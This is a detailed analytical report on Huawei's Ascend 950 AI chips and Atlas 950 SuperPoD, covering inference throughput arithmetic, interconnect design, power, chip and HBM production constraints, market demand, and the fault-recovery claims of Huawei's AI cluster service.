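When a chip processes a prompt (prefill), it uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. When it generates the answer (decoding), it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter before fetching them all again, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

Suppose the Bangkok insurer uses a model with 37 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. (DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, but uses about this many for each token.) Reading a claim of 3,000 tokens takes

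2 × (37 × 10^9) × 3,000 = 2.2 × 10^14 operations

At 1 petaflops, either version of the 950 could do this in 0.22 seconds. To write the answer, the chip must read 37 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and its memory sets a ceiling on how often it can do that:

950DT: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 37 GB = 108 reads a second

950PR: 1,600 GB/s ÷ 37 GB = 43 reads a second

A 500-token answer would therefore take at least 4.6 seconds on the 950DT and 11.6 seconds on the 950PR. An H200 could read the parameters at most 130 times a second, and a B300 216 times. Storing the parameters in FP4 would halve the data to be read and double the maximum rate for each chip, though it might reduce accuracy.

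The 950PR processes prompts as fast as the 950DT and has cheaper memory. An operator can use 950PRs for prompts and pass the resulting key-value cache to 950DTs, which generate the answers. Xu also advises using the 950PR for recommendation systems in shops and on social media, and the 950DT for training. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also split the line because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory for all its chips. Epoch AI's analysts think the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones. The 950PR's memory has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C's.

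The ceiling of 108 tokens a second applies to a single user. With 10 users sharing each read, 108 reads a second give up to 1,080 tokens. Total output would keep rising with more users until the chip's arithmetic speed became the limit, at about 13,500 tokens a second for this model. The 950DT would need 125 simultaneous users to reach that limit, and the 950PR would need 313.

In practice, each user also has a key-value cache, which the chip must read at every step and cannot share with the others. If each cache takes 1 gigabyte, a step for *n* users requires 37 + *n* gigabytes of reading:

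| Users served together | 950DT, tokens/s for each user | 950DT, total | 950PR, tokens/s for each user | 950PR, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 42 | 42 |
| 16 | 75 | 1,208 | 30 | 483 |
| 59 | 42 | 2,458 | 17 | 983 |

At 59 users, the model and the caches fill 96 gigabytes. The 950DT then produces 23 times as many tokens as it does for one user, but uses less than a fifth of its arithmetic capacity. A chip with the promised 144 gigabytes and the same bandwidth could serve 107 users and produce about 2,970 tokens a second, a fifth more than the 96-gigabyte chip. The smaller memory therefore lowers what a seller of tokens can earn from each chip. These figures are upper limits because they leave out software overhead and communication with other chips.

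### How Lingqu carries data and pools memory

According to Techzine, a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 128 computing cabinets, each holding 64 chips, plus 32 communication cabinets, and covers about 1,000 square metres. Its peak performance is 8 exaflops in FP8 and 16 in FP4. The links between its chips have a total bandwidth of 16.3 petabytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*.

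When a chip in an ordinary cluster needs data from another server, software copies the data into a message, a network card sends it, and the receiving side unpacks it. Lingqu lets a chip read or write distant memory directly by address, much as it does its own. Engineers call this memory semantics, and Huawei presents it as the basis for pooling memory across a machine. All the memory shares one address system, so a processor or accelerator can use data wherever it is stored. The same protocol connects all the parts, so data does not have to be translated between formats on the way.

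Huawei advertises 256 terabytes of unified memory addresses for the SuperPoD. That is exactly how much a 48-bit address can cover, counting in powers of two, so the figure probably describes how much memory the system can address, not how much is installed. According to Huawei's cabinet specifications, a 1,024-chip machine has about 98 terabytes of accelerator memory and up to 197 terabytes of ordinary memory.

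*从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes cabinets that hold 64 accelerators and 16 general-purpose processors on blades, which plug directly into one another. Signals are electrical within a cabinet but travel as light through optical fibre between cabinets, because electrical signals at these speeds weaken within a metre or so. Xu put the practical reach of copper cables at two cabinets.

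According to Epoch AI, each cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight such groups, for a total of 8,192 chips. Neighbouring chips have the shortest and strongest connections, while data for a distant chip crosses several shared connections, which may be congested. CloudMatrix384 mostly avoided this problem because its bandwidth hardly fell when data left a server. Epoch AI judges that Huawei could not do the same with 8,192 chips.

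This makes the link speeds in the table harder to compare than they look. In Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei's figure is how fast one chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach its destination more slowly. A better comparison would use bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. Huawei has not published it, according to Epoch AI.

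Huawei's Xu gave a delay of 2.1 microseconds in 2025 and described 3 microseconds as too slow for the SuperPoD. 凤凰网科技 reports that the machine shown in July had a round-trip time of 3 microseconds. Xu did not say whether his figure covered one direction or both, so it is unclear whether the machine met his target. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) says that Lingqu cuts the delay of a single hop, one step along the route, from 2 microseconds to 200 nanoseconds.

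### Why mixture-of-experts models need fast links

Sharing one read of the parameters among many users works less well for a mixture-of-experts model. Different tokens use different experts. If DeepSeek-R1 chose its 8 of 256 at random for each token, the share of a layer's experts that at least one of *n* tokens uses would be

1 − (1 − 8/256)^*n*

The chips have to read 3% of the experts in the layer for one token and 64% for 32 tokens. At 32 tokens, each expert they read is used for fewer than two tokens on average, so batching has almost no advantage.

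It returns when the batch is very large. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert receives 128 on average, close to the 125 at which a 950DT becomes limited by arithmetic. But 4,096 users with 1-gigabyte caches need about 4.1 terabytes of memory, and the model needs another 0.67. Holding all of this takes at least 50 chips with 96 gigabytes each. The operator spreads the experts over those chips, so each chip reads only the few experts it holds and handles tokens from all users.

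The chips then have to exchange data at every such layer. They send each token's intermediate results to the chips with the chosen experts and collect the answers before the next layer can start. That makes two exchanges per layer, so a model with 60 such layers needs 120 per token. If each exchange took 3 microseconds, they would add 0.36 milliseconds per token. At 30 microseconds each, they would add 3.6 milliseconds, a large part of the 15 milliseconds per token allowed by the strictest setting in Huawei's 2025 test.

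Epoch AI considers running mixture-of-experts models the kind of work that best suits Huawei's large machines. The messages between chips are very small, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth, and spreading the experts across many chips makes up for the weakness of each one. Epoch AI warns that the advantage depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Models that use all their parameters for every token gain less from such a large machine.

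### What the links cost

A SuperPoD cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts according to Huawei's specifications, which is almost 1.6 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Sixteen cabinets use 1.6 megawatts, and the 128 computing cabinets of the full design would use 12.8 megawatts, not counting the communication cabinets. The standard cabinets need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. For those data centres, Huawei offers the Atlas 850E, an air-cooled machine that joins up to 96 chips.

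The optical parts take a smaller share of the power than they did in CloudMatrix384. A 1,024-chip machine contains more than 1,300 interconnect chips and more than 4,000 optical modules, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026). That is about four modules per accelerator, down from 18 in the older system, probably because electrical links now connect 64 chips inside a cabinet, up from eight. TechNode reports that Huawei says its next generation will save more than 550 kilowatts by replacing 40,000 modules with a more compact design, a saving of about 14 watts per module. On that basis, 4,000 modules use at least 55 kilowatts, or 3% to 4% of the machine's power.

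Reliability is the harder problem, since a large machine has more parts that can fail. Tao cites Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, in which a cluster of 16,000 Nvidia chips stopped 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 1,024-chip machine would stop about once every two days and an 8,192-chip machine about four times a day. Meta's interruptions had many causes besides the network, but optical links add another. Xu acknowledged that ordinary optical cables were too unreliable for a machine of this size. He said Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting a faulty path and switching to another within hundreds of nanoseconds, without affecting the software. Huawei has not published the failure rates needed to check the 100-fold figure.

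### The claim to be the most powerful

Xu said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for years. He said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for late 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. But he counted each Ascend 950 as one chip, although it contains two pieces of silicon, while counting each piece of silicon in the Nvidia system separately. That system, which Nvidia has since renamed the NVL72, has 72 complete chips with two pieces each. When complete chips are counted in both systems, Xu's figures imply that each Nvidia chip, called Rubin, has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950, twice the ratio that his count implies.

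Xu's comparison also depends on a machine with 8,192 chips. The one Huawei showed in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, as did the one it planned to show in Jinan in October. In September, Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled cluster in the city with room for 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews. Press reports in July and October still gave 8,192 as the maximum, but Huawei's product page lists configurations of 64 or 1,024, and in November 快科技 described 1,024 as the full build. Xu also promised a cluster of 64 full SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips, for the end of 2026. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, the largest project reported so far.

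Sixteen cabinets, with 1,024 chips in total, have a combined peak of 0.94 exaflops in FP8, which Huawei rounds up to 1. If 8 exaflops is 6.7 times the power of Nvidia's Rubin system, that system has about 1.2, so one Nvidia rack would have a higher peak than Huawei's sixteen cabinets. The cabinets have nearly three times the FP8 power of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's older B300, and almost twice the FP4 power.

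Google's systems weaken the claim even for a full-size SuperPoD. Epoch AI notes that Google joins 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in one pod. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, five months before Xu's speech, and puts the pod's peak at 42.5 exaflops in FP8, more than five times that of the full SuperPoD. In Google's design, each chip connects only to its neighbours, and data for distant chips has to pass through others. Huawei could cite this difference in its defence, though its own machine also slows down with distance. The claim holds only if the comparison is limited to Nvidia's systems and uses a SuperPoD several times larger than any seen running.

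Nvidia also has a large advantage in computing power per kilowatt. A SuperPoD cabinet delivers 0.59 petaflops of FP8 per kilowatt. Nvidia's GB200 rack peaks at 360 petaflops and draws about 145 kilowatts, so it delivers 2.5 petaflops per kilowatt, or four times as much. The Huawei figure assumes that a cabinet draws 100 kilowatts, which is probably the maximum, so the gap may be somewhat smaller in use. However, the figure also leaves out any separate communication cabinets. Nvidia says that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, so the gap will probably grow.

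The 950DT comes closest to the B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, but Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. If those prices are right, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but both chips give 0.2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per dollar. That would make the 950DT a reasonable purchase for a company that mainly generates text for many users, if electricity is cheap and the software works.

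Peak figures do not show how fast any of these machines runs a real model, and no independent benchmark of the Ascend 950 appears to be available. 快科技 reports that the SuperPoD uses 45% of its peak, 1.8 times the industry average, and can respond in as little as 5 milliseconds, but it gives no source, model or test conditions for either figure. That implies an industry average of 25%, but developers using Nvidia chips commonly report 35% to 45% in training. A customer could learn more from one published run of a known model that lists the number of chips, the prompt length and the speed per user. Huawei's engineers published these details for the 910C in 2025.

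## Production of Ascend chips and demand for them in China

Huawei has not disclosed how many Ascend 950 chips it has set aside for customers abroad, but it probably has few to spare. Reuters reported in September 2026, the same week Zhou announced the overseas launch date, that Huawei could not meet demand in China and was therefore limiting deliveries abroad. The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение relayed the report in *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). Peddie (2026) also writes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up.

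Every Ascend 950 needs logic silicon, which SMIC makes, and the 950DT also needs high-bandwidth memory. Both are hard to get in China, but the memory is scarcer.

### Making the silicon without the newest machines

A foundry builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns in one exposure. TSMC's newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To draw finer lines than one exposure allows, it splits a layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time, must line up almost perfectly with the last, and can introduce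 defects.

SMIC makes the 950 with its most advanced process, N+3. Epoch AI reports that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. At that pace, any chips that Huawei Cloud had ready on November 30 came from wafers that SMIC started by the end of March.

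The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area, a die of area *A* escapes them all with probability

yield = e^(−*DA*)

Larger dies fail much more often. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives yields of 35% for the Ascend 950's dies, which are about 400 square millimetres, and 18% for the 910C's, which are about 665. A standard wafer fits roughly 143 of the 950's dies or 80 of the 910C's, and each chip needs two dies. One wafer would therefore produce about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs.

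These yields are only illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its defect rates and Huawei rescues some faulty dies by switching off cores. But they suggest that SMIC can make enough wafers. At 25 chips per wafer, a million Ascend 950s would need about 3,300 wafers a month. Even at a yield of 10%, they would need only about 12,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, and that its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase this capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000. SMIC also uses these wafers for phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so it may still limit Huawei's production at times.

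### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory dies very thin, stacks eight or more of them, and connects them through vertical copper channels. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 97% chance of success, only 78% of eight-layer stacks would work. A packaging company then mounts the finished stacks beside the logic dies, and a mistake at that stage wastes both working stacks and working logic dies.

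American export rules bar the three leading manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce it. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the growth in late 2026 will not increase chip output until 2027.

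Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, at 96 gigabytes each. If Huawei fitted the 144 gigabytes it first promised, the same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips. That may be why the SuperPoD on sale has the smaller amount. Huawei also has a stockpile of Samsung memory, but most of it is an older type that suits the 910C and is too slow for the 950DT.

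Huawei designs the 950's memory itself but has revealed little about its production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In late November the company was preparing to present an HBM design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the products Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins can carry more data at once, but the design won't ease the shortage until a factory can make it in volume.

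### Estimates of output in 2026

Forecasts of Ascend output in 2026 range from about 300,000 to 2 million, partly because forecasters count different things. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI based their forecasts on memory supply. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans for its September 2025 report, published in The Japan Times and in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. JP Morgan measured output in silicon area, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumed further growth. He doubled his figures for a second scenario.

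| Forecast | Date | What it counts | 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | finished chips | about 300,000, unless Huawei finds more HBM |
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | dies | up to 1.6 million |
| JP Morgan | 2025 | dies, converted to a size of 700 mm² | 800,000 to 850,000 |
| McGuire, main scenario | December 2025 | finished chips | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | December 2025 | finished chips | 2 million |
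| Huawei's reported target | first half of 2026 | finished 950PRs only | 750,000 |
| Epoch AI, median | 2026 | finished chips of all types | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies amount to only 700,000 chips, because its sources expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a successor with four. The die count includes Huawei's inventory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, so SMIC did not have to make all the dies in 2026. JP Morgan's figure represents enough silicon for 700,000 to 740,000 chips the size of the 950.

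Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The 950PRs do not use HBM, and the 910Cs use memory mostly from the stockpile. The remaining 320,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's 300,000, so the two forecasts may differ less on new supplies of HBM than on total chips.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. This is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total is its 950PR figure, which it took from Huawei's reported target. The 950DT figure is also uncertain, because a quarter of those chips depend on smuggled memory and Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative.

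Forecasts for 2025 differed widely. McGuire reports that in June 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis included chips made with stockpiled TSMC dies, which the Commerce Department may have left out.

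All these forecasts put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip is much faster. It estimates that Huawei's total will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

### Orders from Chinese companies

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demand rose after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April with software tuned for Ascend chips. Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their clouds within hours.

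ByteDance, which owns TikTok, buys more chips from Huawei than from any other Chinese supplier, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX, a much smaller supplier, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026 and handed over some it had meant to use itself. If suppliers are ranked by number of chips, Huawei must be supplying ByteDance with more than 100,000 a year.

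Prices also point to a shortage. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports these changes during 2026:

| Chip | Earlier price, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | about 90,000 | more than 110,000 |
| 950PR | about 60,000 | more than 80,000 |
| 950DT | not given | more than 250,000, up 20% to 50% in two months |

The Straits Times puts the 950DT's price increase at 60%. The chip now costs 250,000 yuan, or about $37,500, nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed when it compared the 950DT with Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI found that the two chips offered equal memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300.

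The largest reported plan is still DeepSeek's, for at least 160,000 950DTs at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models for users and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In full SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips, the order comes to

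160,000 ÷ 8,192 = 19.5, or about 20 machines

As a share of Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, it comes to

160,000 ÷ 320,000 = 50% of all 950DTs

160,000 ÷ 1,070,000 = 15% of all Ascend 950s

160,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 11% of all Ascend chips

At 250,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, half the revenue Huawei expected from all its AI chips in 2026, though DeepSeek may well pay less. DeepSeek also works with Huawei to design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, so Huawei has good reason to serve it before a new customer in Bangkok.

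However, the order will not necessarily take half of a single year's chips. The data centre is still under construction, and TechNode reports that the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips. If deliveries run through 2027, more of the 2026 chips will be available to other customers.

### Nvidia's retreat from China

Chinese companies would need fewer Ascend chips if they could buy freely from Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put that share at zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein analysts estimated Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years.

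Xu's claim is plausible for new, legal sales, but it doesn't show that customers prefer Ascend. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models and that smugglers still bring modest numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China. Even so, analysts expect the shift to Chinese chips to continue. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that both companies should gain share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts suggest Chinese chips will eventually reach that share.

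The H200 could have changed this. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the chip to China. McGuire, who opposed the decision, calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. That many H200s would also have more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 output.

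As of May 2026, Nvidia had not delivered any of them, although Chinese companies had placed orders. American regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, so buyers could hardly satisfy both. If the two governments settled this conflict, Chinese companies might buy fewer Ascends, which would leave Huawei with more to offer outside China.

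### What could be left for customers abroad

McGuire argued in December 2025 that China made too few AI chips to build large data centres both at home and overseas. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but so has Chinese demand.

Huawei could still start a foreign service with few chips. One SuperPoD with 1,024 chips would take 0.3% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026. If Huawei set aside 1%, it would have 3,200 chips, enough for three such machines, and 5% would be enough for 15. In November, Huawei and its partners set up a cluster for foreign customers on China's southern coast with a budget of 1 billion yuan. At September's price, that would buy at most 4,000 950DTs, even if none of it went to buildings, networks or power.

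Three SuperPoDs could serve many more customers for inference than for training. In a year they could complete about 34 training runs like the Bangkok insurer's, which would occupy a whole machine for 32 days. If each customer instead rented eight chips to run a trained model, the three machines could serve 384 customers at once. Huawei can therefore sign up many foreign customers without using much of its chip supply, as long as few of them want to train large models.

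Huawei could also offer the more plentiful 950PR abroad, though its slower memory means it can only partly replace the 950DT.

### The Ascend 960 and the value of older chips

Huawei originally scheduled its next chip, the Ascend 960, for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026, Huawei moved the first version, the 960DT, up nine months to the first quarter of 2027, and a second version, the 960R, up three months to the third quarter, according to Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026).

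The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A seller of tokens could gain more than that. In the earlier example of a 37-gigabyte model with a 1-gigabyte cache for each user, a 96-gigabyte 950DT gave 59 users about 42 tokens a second each. A 960DT could serve 193 users at that speed, more than three times as many. If 960DTs were easy to get, an hour on a 950DT would be worth less than a third as much as an hour on a 960DT, before counting any difference in electricity.

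The new Ascend chips will probably be hard to get at first. Huawei shipped samples of the 950PR in January 2026 and launched it in March, but expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Memory supply may limit the 960DT even more, since each one needs as much memory as three 96-gigabyte 950DTs. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E memory now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a 960DT used eight units, the memory alone would cost $32,000. The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but it is consistent with the rise in Ascend prices.

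A shortage of 960DTs would keep the value of the 950 up. The 910C became more expensive during 2026 even though Huawei had launched a successor. But Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, so the two chips will compete for wafers as well as memory, and Huawei may cut production of the 950 to make room for the 960. Foreign customers might then pay lower rents for 950s that Chinese companies no longer want. A customer who signs a long contract before that happens could overpay, so a short contract, or one with a right to move to the 960, would be safer.

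## What the AI Cluster Service promises

When Zhou announced the service on September 18, 2026, he said that a customer can train a model in the cloud for 40 days with stable operation, that the cluster recovers from a failure within 10 minutes, and that it delivers 20% more tokens than Huawei's previous generation of computing service. The service then opened in China and abroad on the dates he had given.

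The press release for the announcement on LiveNews.co.nz gives "over 40 days", while the Chinese report on 东方财富网 gives 40. According to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026), Zhou claimed an inference efficiency gain of at least 20%, so this figure probably applies to running models, not training them.

Two of the three claims are two years old. *Huawei Announces Major AI Training Upgrade Ahead of iPhone 16 Launch* (Sun, 2024) reported Huawei's announcement in September 2024, when it had not yet released the Ascend 950. Huawei said its Ascend cloud service could train trillion-parameter models for 40 days without interruption, up from 2.8 days, and had cut recovery time from 60 minutes to 10. Matching these figures on new chips and links may have taken a lot of work, but the figures don't show that the 950 is more reliable than its predecessors.

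### Why training runs stop

One failed chip can stop a whole training run, and Meta's cluster of 16,000 Nvidia chips stopped almost eight times a day.

天翼云, China Telecom's cloud business, tells customers to expect an interruption about every two days. It lists broken servers, failed network links, program errors and crashes of the development platform among the usual causes. It also lists a rise in the loss, the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. When that happens, engineers have to stop the run, change its settings and go back to an earlier point. Automatic recovery can't help much with a rising loss, because the machines are working normally.

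To avoid starting over, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the data needed to continue. This includes the model's parameters and the optimizer's records of how each parameter has been changing. In a common setup, these take about 14 bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint of the Bangkok insurer's 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 1 terabyte.

Huawei Cloud's *Resumable Training* explains how a customer restarts a training run by hand. The program saves each checkpoint in a numbered folder and records the latest one in a text file. The customer edits that file to choose a folder, changes a few settings and starts the program again. If a fault interrupts a save and leaves the newest checkpoint incomplete, the system from Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) goes back to the last complete one.

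### How the software recovers

An automatic system has to detect the fault, isolate the faulty machine, replace it, restore the saved state and resume training. Huawei's *Job-Level Rescheduling* describes the simplest version of this process, which is the default in its Ascend cluster software. A training job is split into pods, each of which runs on one machine. After a fault, the software deletes all the job's pods, blocks the faulty device, creates new pods on healthy machines and restarts the training program.

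This method works for almost any fault, but it stops a thousand working chips because one is broken. They all then have to reload the program, reconnect to one another and read the checkpoint. Huawei warns that this takes much longer as a job grows.

The press release mentions a "five-level fast recovery mechanism" without naming the levels. Huawei's *Fault Handling Description*, part of the manual for the same Ascend software, covers five methods that fall back on one another. They are probably the levels Zhou meant, although the manual does not mention AICS:

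| Method | What the software does | Faults it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-level online recovery | retries the failed operation | network faults, including those in Lingqu |
| Process-level online recovery | repairs the damaged data while the program stays in place | network and on-chip memory faults |
| Process-level rescheduling | replaces the failed part of the program and reconnects it to the rest | all that the software supports |
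| Pod-level rescheduling | replaces the failed pods, then restarts training | all that the software supports |
| Job-level rescheduling | replaces every pod and restarts training | all that the software supports |

The three process-level and operator-level methods save the most time. Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model on different groups of chips, and each group trains on different text. If one chip loses its parameters and optimizer records, another group often has the same ones in memory. Huawei's *Process-Level Rescheduling* describes how the software maintains these spare copies. The run can then continue from roughly where it stopped, without going back to a checkpoint that may be an hour old. According to Huawei, recovery time hardly depends on the size of the job.

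Customers have to change their training scripts to use process-level rescheduling, and developers who do not use Huawei's own training package have to adapt more of the code. This adds to the effort of moving software from Nvidia's chips. According to Huawei's *Pod-Level Rescheduling*, neither the pod-level nor the process-level method works if the fault is in the pod with rank 0, the first in the job's numbering. The software then has to restart the whole job.

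Rescheduling also needs a healthy machine to take over. A customer who uses all 1,024 chips of a cluster has no spares unless Huawei keeps some in reserve. Huawei's *Elastic Training* lets the job continue on fewer chips and expand again when a replacement becomes available. Anyone renting a whole cluster should ask whether the price includes spare machines.

Huawei Cloud's *Recovering a Training Job*, updated in May 2026, separately lists five recovery methods for training jobs on the ModelArts platform. They include the pod-level and job-level methods, plus two that restart the program without moving it. One of these two first tries to repair a faulty chip. If the same fault occurs on that chip three times in a row within 24 hours, the system usually takes the machine out of service. The other handles jobs that hang, meaning they stop making progress without reporting an error. A hang can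 cost more than a crash because the customer keeps paying for idle chips until somebody notices.

If a job fails again after three full restarts and the platform can't find a hardware fault, it attributes the failure to the customer's code and ends the job. Customers can set their own limit on restarts, up to 128. All five methods require the customer to save checkpoints regularly and to write code that can resume from them. The pod-level method and the two that restart the program without moving it also need a script that can safely run twice, for example by skipping data it has already downloaded. A badly written script could therefore cause a job to miss the 10-minute target even if Huawei's software worked correctly.

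Other cloud providers offer similar features. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reboots or replaces faulty machines automatically and restarts training from the last checkpoint. If AICS has an advantage, it must be that its recovery is faster or succeeds more often.

### What failures cost

Suppose a cluster fails eight times a day, about as often as Meta's, and each recovery takes the full 10 minutes:

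8 × 10 = 80 minutes a day

80 ÷ 1,440 = 5.6% of the day

Huawei said recovery previously took 60 minutes. At that speed, recovering from the same failures would take eight hours of the day.

The cluster also has to repeat whatever it did after the last checkpoint. If the program saves every hour, a failure destroys 30 minutes of work on average. Eight failures then cost 240 minutes, three times as much as the recoveries themselves. Saving more often reduces this loss, but it usually interrupts training too. If *S* is the time needed to save, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is about

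*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term shrinks as *T* grows, and the second one grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard rule, known as Young's formula:

*T* = √(2*SM*)

If saving takes one minute and failures are three hours apart, the program should save every √(2 × 1 × 180) = 19 minutes.

The table applies the formula to three cluster sizes. The calculations assume that each chip causes interruptions as often as in Meta's cluster, that saving a checkpoint takes one minute, and that every recovery takes 10 minutes and goes back to a checkpoint.

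| Chips | Failures a day | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving | Time lost to repeated work | Time lost to recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 76 minutes | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 27 minutes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 10% |
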